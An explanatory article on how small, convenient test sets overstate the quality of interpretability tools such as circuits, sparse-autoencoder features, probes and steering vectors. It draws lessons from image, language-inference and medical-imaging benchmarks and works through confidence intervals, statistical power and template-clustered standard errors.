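# How Small and Convenient Test Sets Mislead Claims About Interpretability Methods

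## How interpretability tools work and how they are scored

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Its tools include maps of the parts of a language model that handle one point of grammar, catalogues of concepts in the model's internal signals, detectors for some property of a text, and vectors that push the model's answers in a chosen direction. Researchers score the quality of each tool on a particular set of inputs, often a small one that was easy to put together.

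Suppose a researcher builds a detector that uses a language model's internal signals to flag requests for medical advice. She tests it on twenty short, correctly spelled sentences, ten medical and ten not. It classifies nineteen correctly, so she reports 95 percent accuracy. A company then adds the detector to its chat service, where people paste in three pages of lab results, switch languages halfway through, misspell drug names, or mention a headache while asking about a spreadsheet. The company needs to know how accurate the detector is on these messages, but the researcher measured its accuracy only on her twenty sentences.

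### Inside a transformer

Interpretability tools are mostly used on transformers, the network design behind current AI assistants. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises in sequence. The model's activations are the numbers for a particular token in a particular text at some point in the stack. Interpretability tools mostly record activations, or overwrite them to show what changes.

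A layer has two parts. The attention module contains several attention heads that run in parallel. For every token position, each head computes how much weight to give to the positions available to it, and brings over a weighted mix of the information there. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), made up of simple units called neurons, then transforms the result at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer (leaving out a rescaling step) as

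$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the activations that enter layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ for the running total after the attention step. The plus signs are what make the tools possible. Each component adds its own contribution to a shared total, so a researcher can take one contribution out, or swap it for another, and let the rest of the computation run on. After the last layer the model turns the total into a logit for every token in its vocabulary, that is, a raw score for how likely the token is to come next.

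### Circuits, ablation and faithfulness

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a widely used example based on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the circuit is whatever subset of attention heads and connections makes the model prefer "Mary" to "John".

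A circuit-finding method takes a model and a task and returns a list of components and connections. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a distribution over prompts, a rule that fixes the correct answer for each prompt, and a measure of success. One automated method that Barez and colleagues describe starts at the output and works backwards, overwriting the signal on one connection at a time and discarding the connection if the output hardly changes. Faster methods estimate all these effects together from gradients. With both approaches, researchers usually average the effects over the task's prompts, so the prompts shape the circuit before anybody scores it. Some work skips the averaging, such as *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which mostly studies graphs of the model's computation on one prompt at a time.

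A circuit diagram can look convincing and still misdescribe the model, as *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) points out, and so it needs a test. The usual test is ablation: replacing a component's activation with zero, with an average, or with its value on another input, to see what changes. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and checks whether the behaviour survives. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit, running alone in this way, reproduces the behaviour of the full model. Mueller and colleagues compute it as

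$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is some measure of the behaviour, $N$ the full network, $C$ the circuit, and $\varnothing$ the network with every component ablated.

For the sentence about the apple, let $m$ be the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Suppose $m$ is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 for the fully ablated model, and 3.3 for the circuit. Then $f = (3.3 - 0.5)/(4.0 - 0.5) = 2.8/3.5 = 0.80$, and a paper would report that the circuit recovers 80 percent of the behaviour. A value of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and a value of 1 means it matches the full model's $m$. Values above 1 are possible.

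With more than one prompt, the common practice is to average the margins before dividing. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the formula that way. Suppose there are two prompts, with the full model at 4.0 and the ablated model at 0.5 on both, and suppose the circuit gives 6.0 on one prompt and 0.6 on the other. The average is 3.3 and faithfulness is again 0.80, although the circuit overshoots badly on one prompt and has nearly lost the behaviour on the other. (Zhang and colleagues use a stricter measure, the share of prompts on which circuit and model pick the same answer.)

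A faithfulness score also depends on what the researcher puts in place of the ablated activations. Zeros are simple, but Arora and colleagues caution that they can put the model into states it would never reach on real text. Averages have a similar problem, and they also remove variation that the model may need. Activations from a matched prompt are realistic, but swapping them in has no effect on a component that does the same work on both prompts, so the test misses that component's contribution. An average over prompts from a single template has a related flaw. It preserves whatever is constant across the template, so the circuit receives that information even if its own components don't compute it. The choice of prompts therefore affects a faithfulness score through both the inputs and the replacement values. Mueller and colleagues say that the replacement input largely defines the task.

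### Features and their verbal explanations

A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations that researchers take to stand for a concept. Single neurons are often poor candidates because many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to approximate activations $h$ as a weighted sum of a few features from a large dictionary. This gives $h \approx Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the features and $z$ lists their strengths, nearly all of them zero. Training penalises both the gap between $h$ and $Dz$ and the total strength of the active features.

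An SAE is trained on a large set of activations from ordinary text and produces a dictionary of thousands or even millions of unlabeled directions. To evaluate the dictionary as a whole, researchers report how closely its reconstructions match the original activations, and how much of the model's performance at predicting text remains when the reconstructions replace them.

Names come from a further step, which van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, describe. One language model writes a short description of the feature, working from passages on which the feature is active. Another language model then has to predict, from the description alone, where the feature is active in passages that the first did not use. There are several ways to turn this into a score:

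- In simulation, the scoring model predicts the feature's strength token by token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths.
- In detection, it sorts whole passages into those that activate the feature and those that don't. The score is the chance that a random activating passage ranks above a random non-activating one, so guessing earns 0.5.
- Fuzzing is detection at the level of tokens: the scoring model judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the description.

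The detection test they use compares the passages that activate the feature most strongly with randomly drawn ones. It leaves out passages with weak or moderate activation, where a description is most likely to be wrong. Van der Ben and colleagues also state that they study the reliability of such scores (whether they repeat) and leave open their validity (whether they measure interpretability at all).

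### Probes and steering vectors

A probe, such as the medical-advice detector above, is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a property of the input or output. Its builder records activations for labelled examples and fits weights that predict the labels. In the simplest case, the probe computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where the function $g$ turns a weighted sum of the activations $h$ into a prediction $\hat{y}$. Researchers report the probe's accuracy or another standard measure for classifiers.

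Probe accuracy is limited evidence even when the test set is sound. Barez and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but that the model may never use it. A flexible enough probe can also succeed by memorising. One safeguard is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract the resulting accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. A probe with 95 percent accuracy on the real labels and 60 percent on the random ones has a "selectivity" of 35 points.

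A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to shift its behaviour. The most common method takes the average activations on examples of the wanted behaviour and subtracts the average on examples of the unwanted behaviour. It then multiplies the difference by a strength $\alpha$ and adds the result to the activations while the model runs. If $\alpha$ is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the text tends to become unusable, so a score has to reflect both the change in behaviour and the damage to the text.

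The benchmark *AxBench* uses another language model as the judge. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes the AxBench score as the harmonic mean of three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the request. *AxBench* (2025) instructs the judge to give the middle rating of 1 only when the concept appears minimally or awkwardly. The lowest rating has the most effect on a harmonic mean, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0.

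*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses logits instead. It applies the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, averages the logit difference over the test set at each strength, and fits a straight line to the averages. The slope of that line is the vector's "steerability". The paper also measures the share of examples on which steering has the opposite of its intended effect, which the slope would hide because it is fitted to averages.

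### What a quality claim contains

For all four kinds of tool, a claim about quality has three parts: a score, the sample it was computed on, and the target population, which is the full range of inputs the claim is meant to cover. Papers always report the score and usually describe the sample, but they tend to leave the population implicit. For example, "This circuit identifies the indirect object" could refer to one sentence frame with different names in it, all English sentences in which one person gives something to another, or every text in which the model has to infer who receives something. A faithfulness score of 0.80 on the single frame directly supports the first reading, but extending it to the other two requires further argument.

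NIST's *New Report* (2026), which summarises statistical guidance from the US standards institute, names the two quantities that get confused here. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the test's fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The detector's benchmark accuracy is 95 percent, but we can only estimate its generalized accuracy, with an error that depends on how the twenty prompts were chosen.

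The standard precaution is to test on held-out data, meaning examples used neither to build a tool nor to choose its settings. Mueller and colleagues provide one set of examples for finding circuits, another for tuning the method, a public test set, and a private one that users of the benchmark never see. The rule about settings is easy to break. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) tries six strengths for its steering vectors and reports the best average score. This is common practice, but if researchers use the same prompts to pick the strength and compute the score, they are no longer held out, and the score will tend to be a little high.

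Holding out test data also doesn't correct for drawing all the data from a narrow source. Arora and colleagues use a grammar benchmark in which the task is to match a verb to its subject. They find each circuit on 300 pairs of sentences and score it on 40 others, and all 340 pairs come from the same simple template. Scoring on the 40 pairs can show that a circuit fits only the particular words in the 300, but not whether it still explains agreement in other text, such as a newspaper article.

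### Convenience sets and why researchers use them

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) treats a benchmark's items as a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and defines convenience sampling as drawing them from readily accessible data. Its example is a mathematics benchmark that reuses an exam taken without calculators. Because the exam's numbers were chosen to make the arithmetic easy, a model's results on it would not predict how well the model handles large numbers. Similarly, a convenience set is a test set chosen because it is easy to build or handle, not because it represents the inputs the claim is about. Whether a test set fits this definition depends on the claim, so forty sentences built from one template are a good test of a claim about that template.

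Such a set can differ from the target population in several ways, often in more than one at once:

- It may have too few items. With twenty prompts, one prompt more or less moves the score by five points.
- All items may share one template, so that sentence structure, word order and the position of the key word never vary.
- The tool's own output may have picked the items, as when a feature's test passages are the ones that activate it most.
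- The wording may be clean, with no typing errors, digressions or mixed languages.
- The texts may be short. Van der Ben and colleagues score features on sequences of 32 tokens, about the length of one long sentence, while a pasted contract runs to thousands.
- The behaviours may be familiar ones, on which earlier researchers have already tuned their methods. Mueller and colleagues chose two of their four tasks because the field had studied them extensively and the other two because it had not, partly out of this worry.

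Researchers have decent reasons for working this way. Small test sets save computation and money, because testing connections one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each, and scoring explanations or steered text means paying for calls to another language model. Matched prompts also give researchers more control. If two prompts differ only in "parent" and "parents", a change in the verb must come from that difference, whereas two natural paragraphs differ in many ways. Arora and colleagues note that real data are messy, and that for many interesting behaviours researchers may have no hypothesis from which to build matched pairs. Templates also supply the right answer, since whoever wrote the sentence knows who received the apple. Mueller and colleagues go further by training a model to contain a circuit they already know, so that they can check a method's results against it.

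Barez and colleagues also write that existing work often reports results on carefully selected examples or on capabilities where a method does well, and may leave out the failures and the share of cases covered. A reader can't tell from the score alone whether researchers chose the test set to control the experiment or, less defensibly, because the method did well on it.

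## Test sets that overstated performance elsewhere in machine learning

Researchers in other areas of machine learning have re-examined widely used test sets and worked out how much the scores overstated performance. The best-known cases date from 2018 and 2019 and involve models that are long outdated. Researchers have continued to study these test sets, and in two of the cases they found that the original explanation was incomplete.

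### Image recognition: lower scores, nearly the same ranking

For almost ten years, researchers compared image classifiers on two collections of labelled pictures, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also tuned their models on the test pictures, so the rising scores might have reflected a better fit to those particular pictures. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) checked this with new test sets of 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. The researchers built these sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could, including the picture sources and labelling instructions.

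Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the top model went from 82.9 percent to 72.2 percent. Chance can't explain that drop, because with 10,000 pictures it shifts accuracy by only about one point in either direction.

The order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, a straight line predicts the new accuracy from the old one:

$$a_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,a_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

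By this formula, a model that scored 80 percent on the old pictures gets 68.6 on the new ones, and a model that scored 75 gets about 63, so the gap between them grows slightly, from 5 points to 5.6. The newest and most heavily tuned models lost slightly less than the others, though they should have lost the most if years of tuning had fitted models to the old test pictures. The first-ranked model fell to third and the fourth rose to first, but those two had been only 0.4 points apart on the old pictures, and both scored 72.2 on the new ones. The old scores were therefore a good basis for choosing between models, but 82.9 percent, quoted as the accuracy to expect on new photographs, could have been more than ten points too high.

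To find out why the scores fell, Recht and colleagues varied how they chose the pictures. At least ten paid workers had looked at each candidate, and its "selection frequency" was the share of them who picked it as an example of its category. The researchers built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool, all with correct labels:

| Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy from the original test |
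|---|---|
| 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| 0.93 | +2.1 points |

One decision about how clear-cut the pictures should be changed accuracy by 14 points, about as much as the spread among nearly all the neural networks tested.

The set with the 11.8-point drop was supposed to be as difficult as the original, because Recht and colleagues had matched the two on selection frequency. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the matching was flawed. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how clear a picture is. The ImageNet pictures had already passed a quality filter, but the new candidates had not. A picture that eight out of ten workers select is therefore more likely to be an unclear one with a high count by chance if it comes from the unfiltered pool than if it comes from ImageNet.

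Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each picture and found average selection frequencies of 85.2 percent for the original set and 80.7 percent for the new one. After they corrected for this difference, only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the new test was harder than its builders intended. ImageNet is a weaker example of an inflated score than people often think, but it clearly shows how much a score depends on the clarity of the examples. Interpretability researchers make a similar choice when they pick clean examples, usually with no measurement like selection frequency to report. They also can't assume that their methods would keep the same ranking on a new test, as the ImageNet models did, because that result was based on thousands of pictures rather than a few dozen prompts.

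### Language inference: right answers from half the question

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first (the premise) makes the second (the hypothesis) true, makes it false, or does neither. The best-known dataset for this task, SNLI, has about 570,000 sentence pairs. Its builders showed crowd workers an image caption and asked them to write three hypotheses, one for each answer.

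In 2018, two groups independently trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task is impossible without the premise, so such a classifier should do no better than always giving the most common answer, which scores 34.3 percent on SNLI. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, got 67.0 percent on SNLI, and 53.9 and 52.3 percent on the two test sets of MultiNLI, a more varied successor where the most common answer scores about 35. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, got 69.0 percent on SNLI and beat the most common answer on six of the ten datasets they tried. On one of those six, their classifier scored 86.6 percent, while the best published result for a model that read both sentences was 80.6.

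The classifiers were detecting the habits of people who had to write many sentences quickly. To make a hypothesis false, workers often added "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. To leave its truth uncertain, they added a purpose or another detail, so these sentences tended to be longer. To make it true, they replaced a specific word such as "dog" with a general one such as "animal". The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their sample answers included "animals outdoors" and "to catch a stick".

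SNLI's held-out test set gave no warning, because its pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs and contained the same clues. What exposed the problem was a baseline that lacked information the task requires. (Passages used to score feature explanations can contain clues of a similar kind.)

Gururangan and colleagues then split the SNLI test set into easy pairs, which their classifier had answered correctly, and hard pairs, which it had got wrong. The best full model they tested scored 86.5 percent overall, 93.4 percent on the easy pairs and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues. This doesn't quite follow, because pairs without obvious clues may also be harder for other reasons.

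Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested more directly whether models ignore the context. They took pairs from SNLI and a related dataset that simple models had answered correctly, and rewrote the context so that the right answer changed while the sentence with the clues stayed the same. A model that used only the clues would keep its old answer and be wrong every time. On 600 rewritten examples, a full model was right 75 to 90 percent of the time for seven of the eight kinds of change and 42 percent of the time for the eighth, so it did use the context for most kinds of change. A broader follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that full models may still rely on the clues, depending on the task and the dataset. A flawed test therefore inflates the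 evidence for an ability, but the flaw alone doesn't show that the model lacks it.

Some newer datasets are harder for hypothesis-only models, while others are easier. These models do poorly on *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a deliberately harder benchmark, although in two of its three rounds a strong model that read both sentences did little better. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave three language models the SNLI instructions originally given to crowd workers. Hypothesis-only classifiers scored 86 to 96 percent on the resulting datasets, compared with 72 percent for the same type of classifier on the human-written sentences. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 training pairs. The models were from 2023 and the researchers deliberately left the output unfiltered, but test prompts that a language model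 writes in bulk may have similar biases.

### Chest X-rays: a large test set from the wrong place

A very large test set can still come from too few places. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, simulated a screening task with 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions, 112,120 of them from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. They tested neural networks on X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied the training data and on X-rays from elsewhere, and found that performance varied between sites.

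An invented example shows how this can happen. Researchers usually score such classifiers by AUROC, the same ranking measure as in the detection test for features, here applied to sick and healthy patients. Suppose a researcher pools 1,000 X-rays from each of two hospitals. At the first, 300 of the patients have pneumonia, and at the second only 20 do. Now take a classifier that can recognise the hospital, perhaps from the contrast of its scanner, and nothing else. It gives every X-ray from the first hospital the higher score. That puts 300 of the 320 sick patients in the high group and 980 of the 1,680 healthy ones in the low group, so

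$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{300}{320} + \tfrac{980}{1680}\right) \approx 0.76$$

The classifier uses no information about lungs, and within either hospital it does no better than guessing. Yet it would still score about 0.76 on held-out X-rays from the same pool, and testing it on a hundred times as many would only make that estimate more precise.

Later studies report real losses of a similar size. In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, a network scored 0.85 on chest X-rays from its own source and 0.73 on another collection. The paper attributes the drop to shortcuts of this kind. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* compared a model designed to be interpretable with several ordinary ones. All did worse on outside data, by 0.12 on average, so the interpretable design gave no obvious protection. *A practical guide to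 the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a systematic review in which most models did worse on outside data and almost a quarter of the studies reported a drop of more than 0.10.

Some models, however, perform as well on data from a new site. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, a review, lists a brain-scan classifier whose accuracy went from 96.4 percent to 98.2 percent at a second hospital. It also lists a classifier for movement and handwriting data that fell from about 82 percent to between 38 and 65 percent when researchers tested it on languages left out of its training. Because results vary this much, readers cannot adjust a single-site score by a standard amount. Published results from second sites may also be better than is typical. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, only 18.8 percent of the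 studies had tested on outside data, and the review suggests that research groups with stronger methods may be more inclined to do so.

### How common these weaknesses are

These cases are known because someone checked. Bean and colleagues instead examined how often benchmark builders take precautions. A team of 29 experts reviewed 445 papers, published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark.

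The paper reports that 12.3 percent of the benchmarks relied entirely on convenience sampling, but it is inconsistent about how many relied on it in part. Its results section adds "another 27.0%", which would total 39.3 percent, while its recommendations give 27.0 percent as the share of benchmarks that used convenience sampling. Only 17.1 percent of the benchmarks used random sampling for at least some of their items.

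Statistical practice was even weaker, with only 16.0 percent of the papers using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) warns that reported differences between systems could therefore be due to chance. That is surely true of some differences, but a ten-point gap on thousands of questions is probably real even without a statistical test.

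These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review counts practices and doesn't estimate how much too high any particular score was.

### Why an inflated score is harder to notice in interpretability

The test items in all of these fields have right answers. Recht and colleagues could ask people what a new picture showed, and a patient either has pneumonia or doesn't. Interpretability researchers usually have no right answers to check their results against. A high faithfulness score doesn't establish that a circuit contains the parts the model uses, because nobody has a list of those parts.

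Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give a hypothetical example from translation into Spanish, where the word for "the" depends on gender. In their dataset, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A researcher finds a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form. "It responds to doctors" and "it responds to men" both fit every sentence, but only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession. More sentences of the same kind can't show which description is right. A sentence about a female doctor could, but the researcher has to think of writing one, because the model makes no errors on the existing data that would reveal the problem.

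Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, avoided this problem by training the models themselves. They taught two copies of a small language model to turn English requests into database queries. The requests used synonyms for the column names, so the model was supposed to look up the real names in a description of the database. One copy had this description during training. The other never did, but it still got 93.5 percent of table and column names right on new requests.

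The researchers then used 100 pairs of prompts to check whether each copy's answers depended on the description through a consistent internal route. The copy trained with the description passed on 76 percent of the pairs. The copy trained without it passed on 59 percent, which is high for a model that never had the chance to learn the intended method. Accuracy at producing the whole query separated the two copies slightly better, at 94.0 percent against 72.1 percent. Habibi and colleagues could tell that 59 percent was a poor result only because they knew how they had trained that copy. In someone else's model, the same number might have looked like decent evidence of the right mechanism. They conclude that setting a pass mark will require control tasks where the mechanism is already known.

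## What a score from a few examples can establish

Habibi and colleagues measured the 59 percent on 100 pairs of prompts. Another 100 pairs would have given a somewhat different figure, and a short calculation shows how different it could have been.

### The standard error

Suppose a researcher scores a tool on $n$ prompts that she drew independently from the target population, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single score. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the sum of the scores has variance $n\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $n$ to get the mean divides the variance by $n^2$, which leaves $\sigma^2/n$. The standard error is the square root of this, with the standard deviation $s$ of the observed scores in place of the unknown $\sigma$:

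$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The standard error is the typical distance between the average on one sample and the average over the whole population. It is estimated by dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many prompts. If a circuit's scores on 40 prompts average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error is 0.047. The usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the average, so here it runs from 0.71 to 0.89.

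When each answer is simply right or wrong, the score is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Its variance is $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$, which gives

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is 4.9 percentage points for a score of 59 out of 100 and 6.7 for 18 out of 20. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends printing the standard error under every score, along with the number of questions. Miller treats a test's questions as random draws from a larger population that nobody sees in full, and the standard error formulas depend on that assumption.

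### Why the usual interval fails on small sets

For 18 correct out of 20, the usual interval runs from 77 to 103 percent. For 20 out of 20, it runs from 100 to 100, even though twenty correct answers can't prove that the tool never fails. The formula gives these implausible intervals for two reasons. The factor 1.96 comes from the normal (bell-shaped) curve, which describes averages well only when samples are large. The formula also estimates the error from the observed score, so a lucky perfect score makes the estimated error zero.

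These failures are fairly common. A tool that is right 90 percent of the time gets a perfect score on 20 prompts about 12 percent of the time, and the interval then misses the true value. The interval also misses for some other scores, so the "95 percent" interval contains the true value only 88 percent of the time.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured this on 80,000 simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. Bootstrap intervals, made by repeatedly resampling the observed data, also fell short. Bowyer and colleagues advise against normal-approximation intervals for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions, but deliberately avoid naming an exact cutoff. They don't object to these intervals for tests with thousands of questions, the case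 Miller mainly has in mind.

One replacement is the Wilson interval. It goes through the possible true values $p$ and keeps those that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score $\hat p$, using the standard error that $p$ itself implies. Solving for the endpoints, with $z = 1.96$, gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

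For 18 correct answers out of 20, the interval is 70 to 97 percent. For the medical-advice detector, which got 19 out of 20, it is 76 to 99 percent, so the researcher's "95 percent accuracy" is compatible with a detector that gets one answer in five wrong. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally plausible. After $k$ correct answers out of $n$, the interval is the middle 95 percent of a Beta distribution with parameters $1+k$ and $1+n-k$. For 18 out of 20, this is again 70 to 97 percent. Either method takes a few lines of Python.

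A perfect score on a small test is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the true failure rate is $r$, the chance of passing 20 independent prompts is $(1-r)^{20}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives $r = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$, so a tool that fails on one input in seven has about a 5 percent chance of a perfect score. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 percent by the same standard would take 299 prompts without a failure.

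### Comparing two methods

Most papers want to show that one method beats another, and this takes more data because both scores contain error. Suppose method A is truly 85 percent accurate and method B 90 percent, and each gets its own set of $n$ prompts. The variance of the difference between their scores is

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.15 + 0.90 \times 0.10}{n} = \frac{0.2175}{n}$$

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. For 80 percent power at the usual 5 percent false-alarm rate, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors wide: 1.96 to reach significance, and another 0.84 so that the result gets there four times out of five. This requires

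$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times 0.2175}{0.05^2} \approx 680$$

prompts for each method. With 50 prompts each, the chance of detecting the gap is only about 12 percent, so a paper that reports "no significant difference" at that size has learned very little.

Testing both methods on the same prompts usually makes the comparison much less noisy. Each prompt scores +1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right and 0 if they agree. The average is still 0.05, but if the methods disagree on a share $d$ of the prompts, the variance of a single score is $d - 0.05^2$. Prompts that are easy or hard for both methods no longer add noise.

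| Share of prompts on which A and B disagree | Shared prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 22% (their errors are unrelated) | about 680 |
| 10% | about 306 |
| 5% (B is right wherever A is) | about 149 |

Miller calls the gain from pairing "free" because it only requires keeping the result for every question. In the same paper's worked example, detecting a three-point gap between two models with correlated scores takes 969 questions even with pairing, and Miller suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000. The paired version of the normal interval is also too narrow on small test sets, and Bowyer and colleagues provide a Bayesian version for that case.

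If the output is random, as with steered text, researchers can also generate several answers per prompt. In one of Miller's examples, a second answer reduces the variance of the average by a third, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of prompts.

### Prompts that share a template

All these formulas assume the prompts are independent. A thousand sentences made by putting different names into twenty templates are not independent, because a circuit that handles one sentence from a template will probably handle the others.

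Let each template supply $m$ prompts, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the scores of two prompts from the same template. Each of the $n$ prompts now has $m-1$ relatives, and each of these adds $\rho\sigma^2$ to the variance of the sum. The total is $n\sigma^2[1 + (m-1)\rho]$ instead of $n\sigma^2$. The effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision, is therefore

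$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 1,000 prompts, 20 templates and $\rho = 0.2$, the denominator is $1 + 49 \times 0.2 = 10.8$, so the effective sample size is about 93. If the tool gets 90 percent right, the margin of error is about 6 points, compared with 2 for 1,000 independent prompts. Adding more names to the same 20 templates barely helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 100 at this $\rho$. Spreading the 1,000 prompts across 200 templates would raise it to about 556.

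Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how well this formula predicts the spread of real scores. One of the benchmarks, GSM-Symbolic, generates variants of grade-school maths problems from templates. For each row below, Qiu drew 100 problems a thousand times and checked how often an ordinary 95 percent interval contained the score on the full pool.

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of the "95%" interval |
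|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide throughout, since its formula ignores templates. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, so high that a thousand prompts from twenty templates would provide only as much information as 27 independent prompts. In a second benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, the groups are the 12 software projects that supplied the programming tasks, and the correlation was typically about 0.03. Researchers therefore have to measure $\rho$ for their own prompts. The simple formula also underestimated how much the spread would grow from the first row to the last. It predicted 2.8-fold growth, but the spread grew 3.5-fold on problems held out for the check. Qiu attributes the error to the limited supply of templates. The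 100 × 1 draws use up a large part of the pool, so they vary less than draws from an unlimited supply would.

The standard remedy is a clustered standard error, which accounts for how scores within each group vary together. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Researchers can also resample whole groups, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with questions and their paraphrases. That paper also cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60 percent too small. The software library *evalci* (2026) automates the paired, clustered and power calculations, using methods that are all decades old, according to its documentation.

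Both remedies need a decent number of groups. When Qiu resampled whole templates, the intervals covered the pool score 85 percent of the time with ten templates. On SWE-bench, when all tasks came from a single project, the intervals never covered the pool score, because one project contains no information about how projects differ. Estimating $\rho$ beforehand from other data and using it to widen the ordinary interval brought coverage back to between 93 and 98 percent. Likewise, a researcher who has tested a circuit on only one template can't calculate from those scores how much scores vary between templates, and has to get that information from other templates.

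### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists ran into the same problem, which Herbert Clark named the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973. He built on a thought experiment by Edmund Coleman, which *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells. Suppose people do a task equally well with nouns and verbs. One experimenter tests many people on a random set of each and finds a significant advantage for nouns. Another experimenter picks different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs.

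Both results could hold up with any number of new participants, because each set of words really does differ a little in difficulty. But the words are a sample too, and it is a mistake to assume that other nouns and verbs would have given the same result. In a circuit study, the templates correspond to Clark's words, and the names that fill them correspond to the participants. Testing a thousand names on three templates can establish precisely how a circuit performs on those templates, but not how it performs on others.

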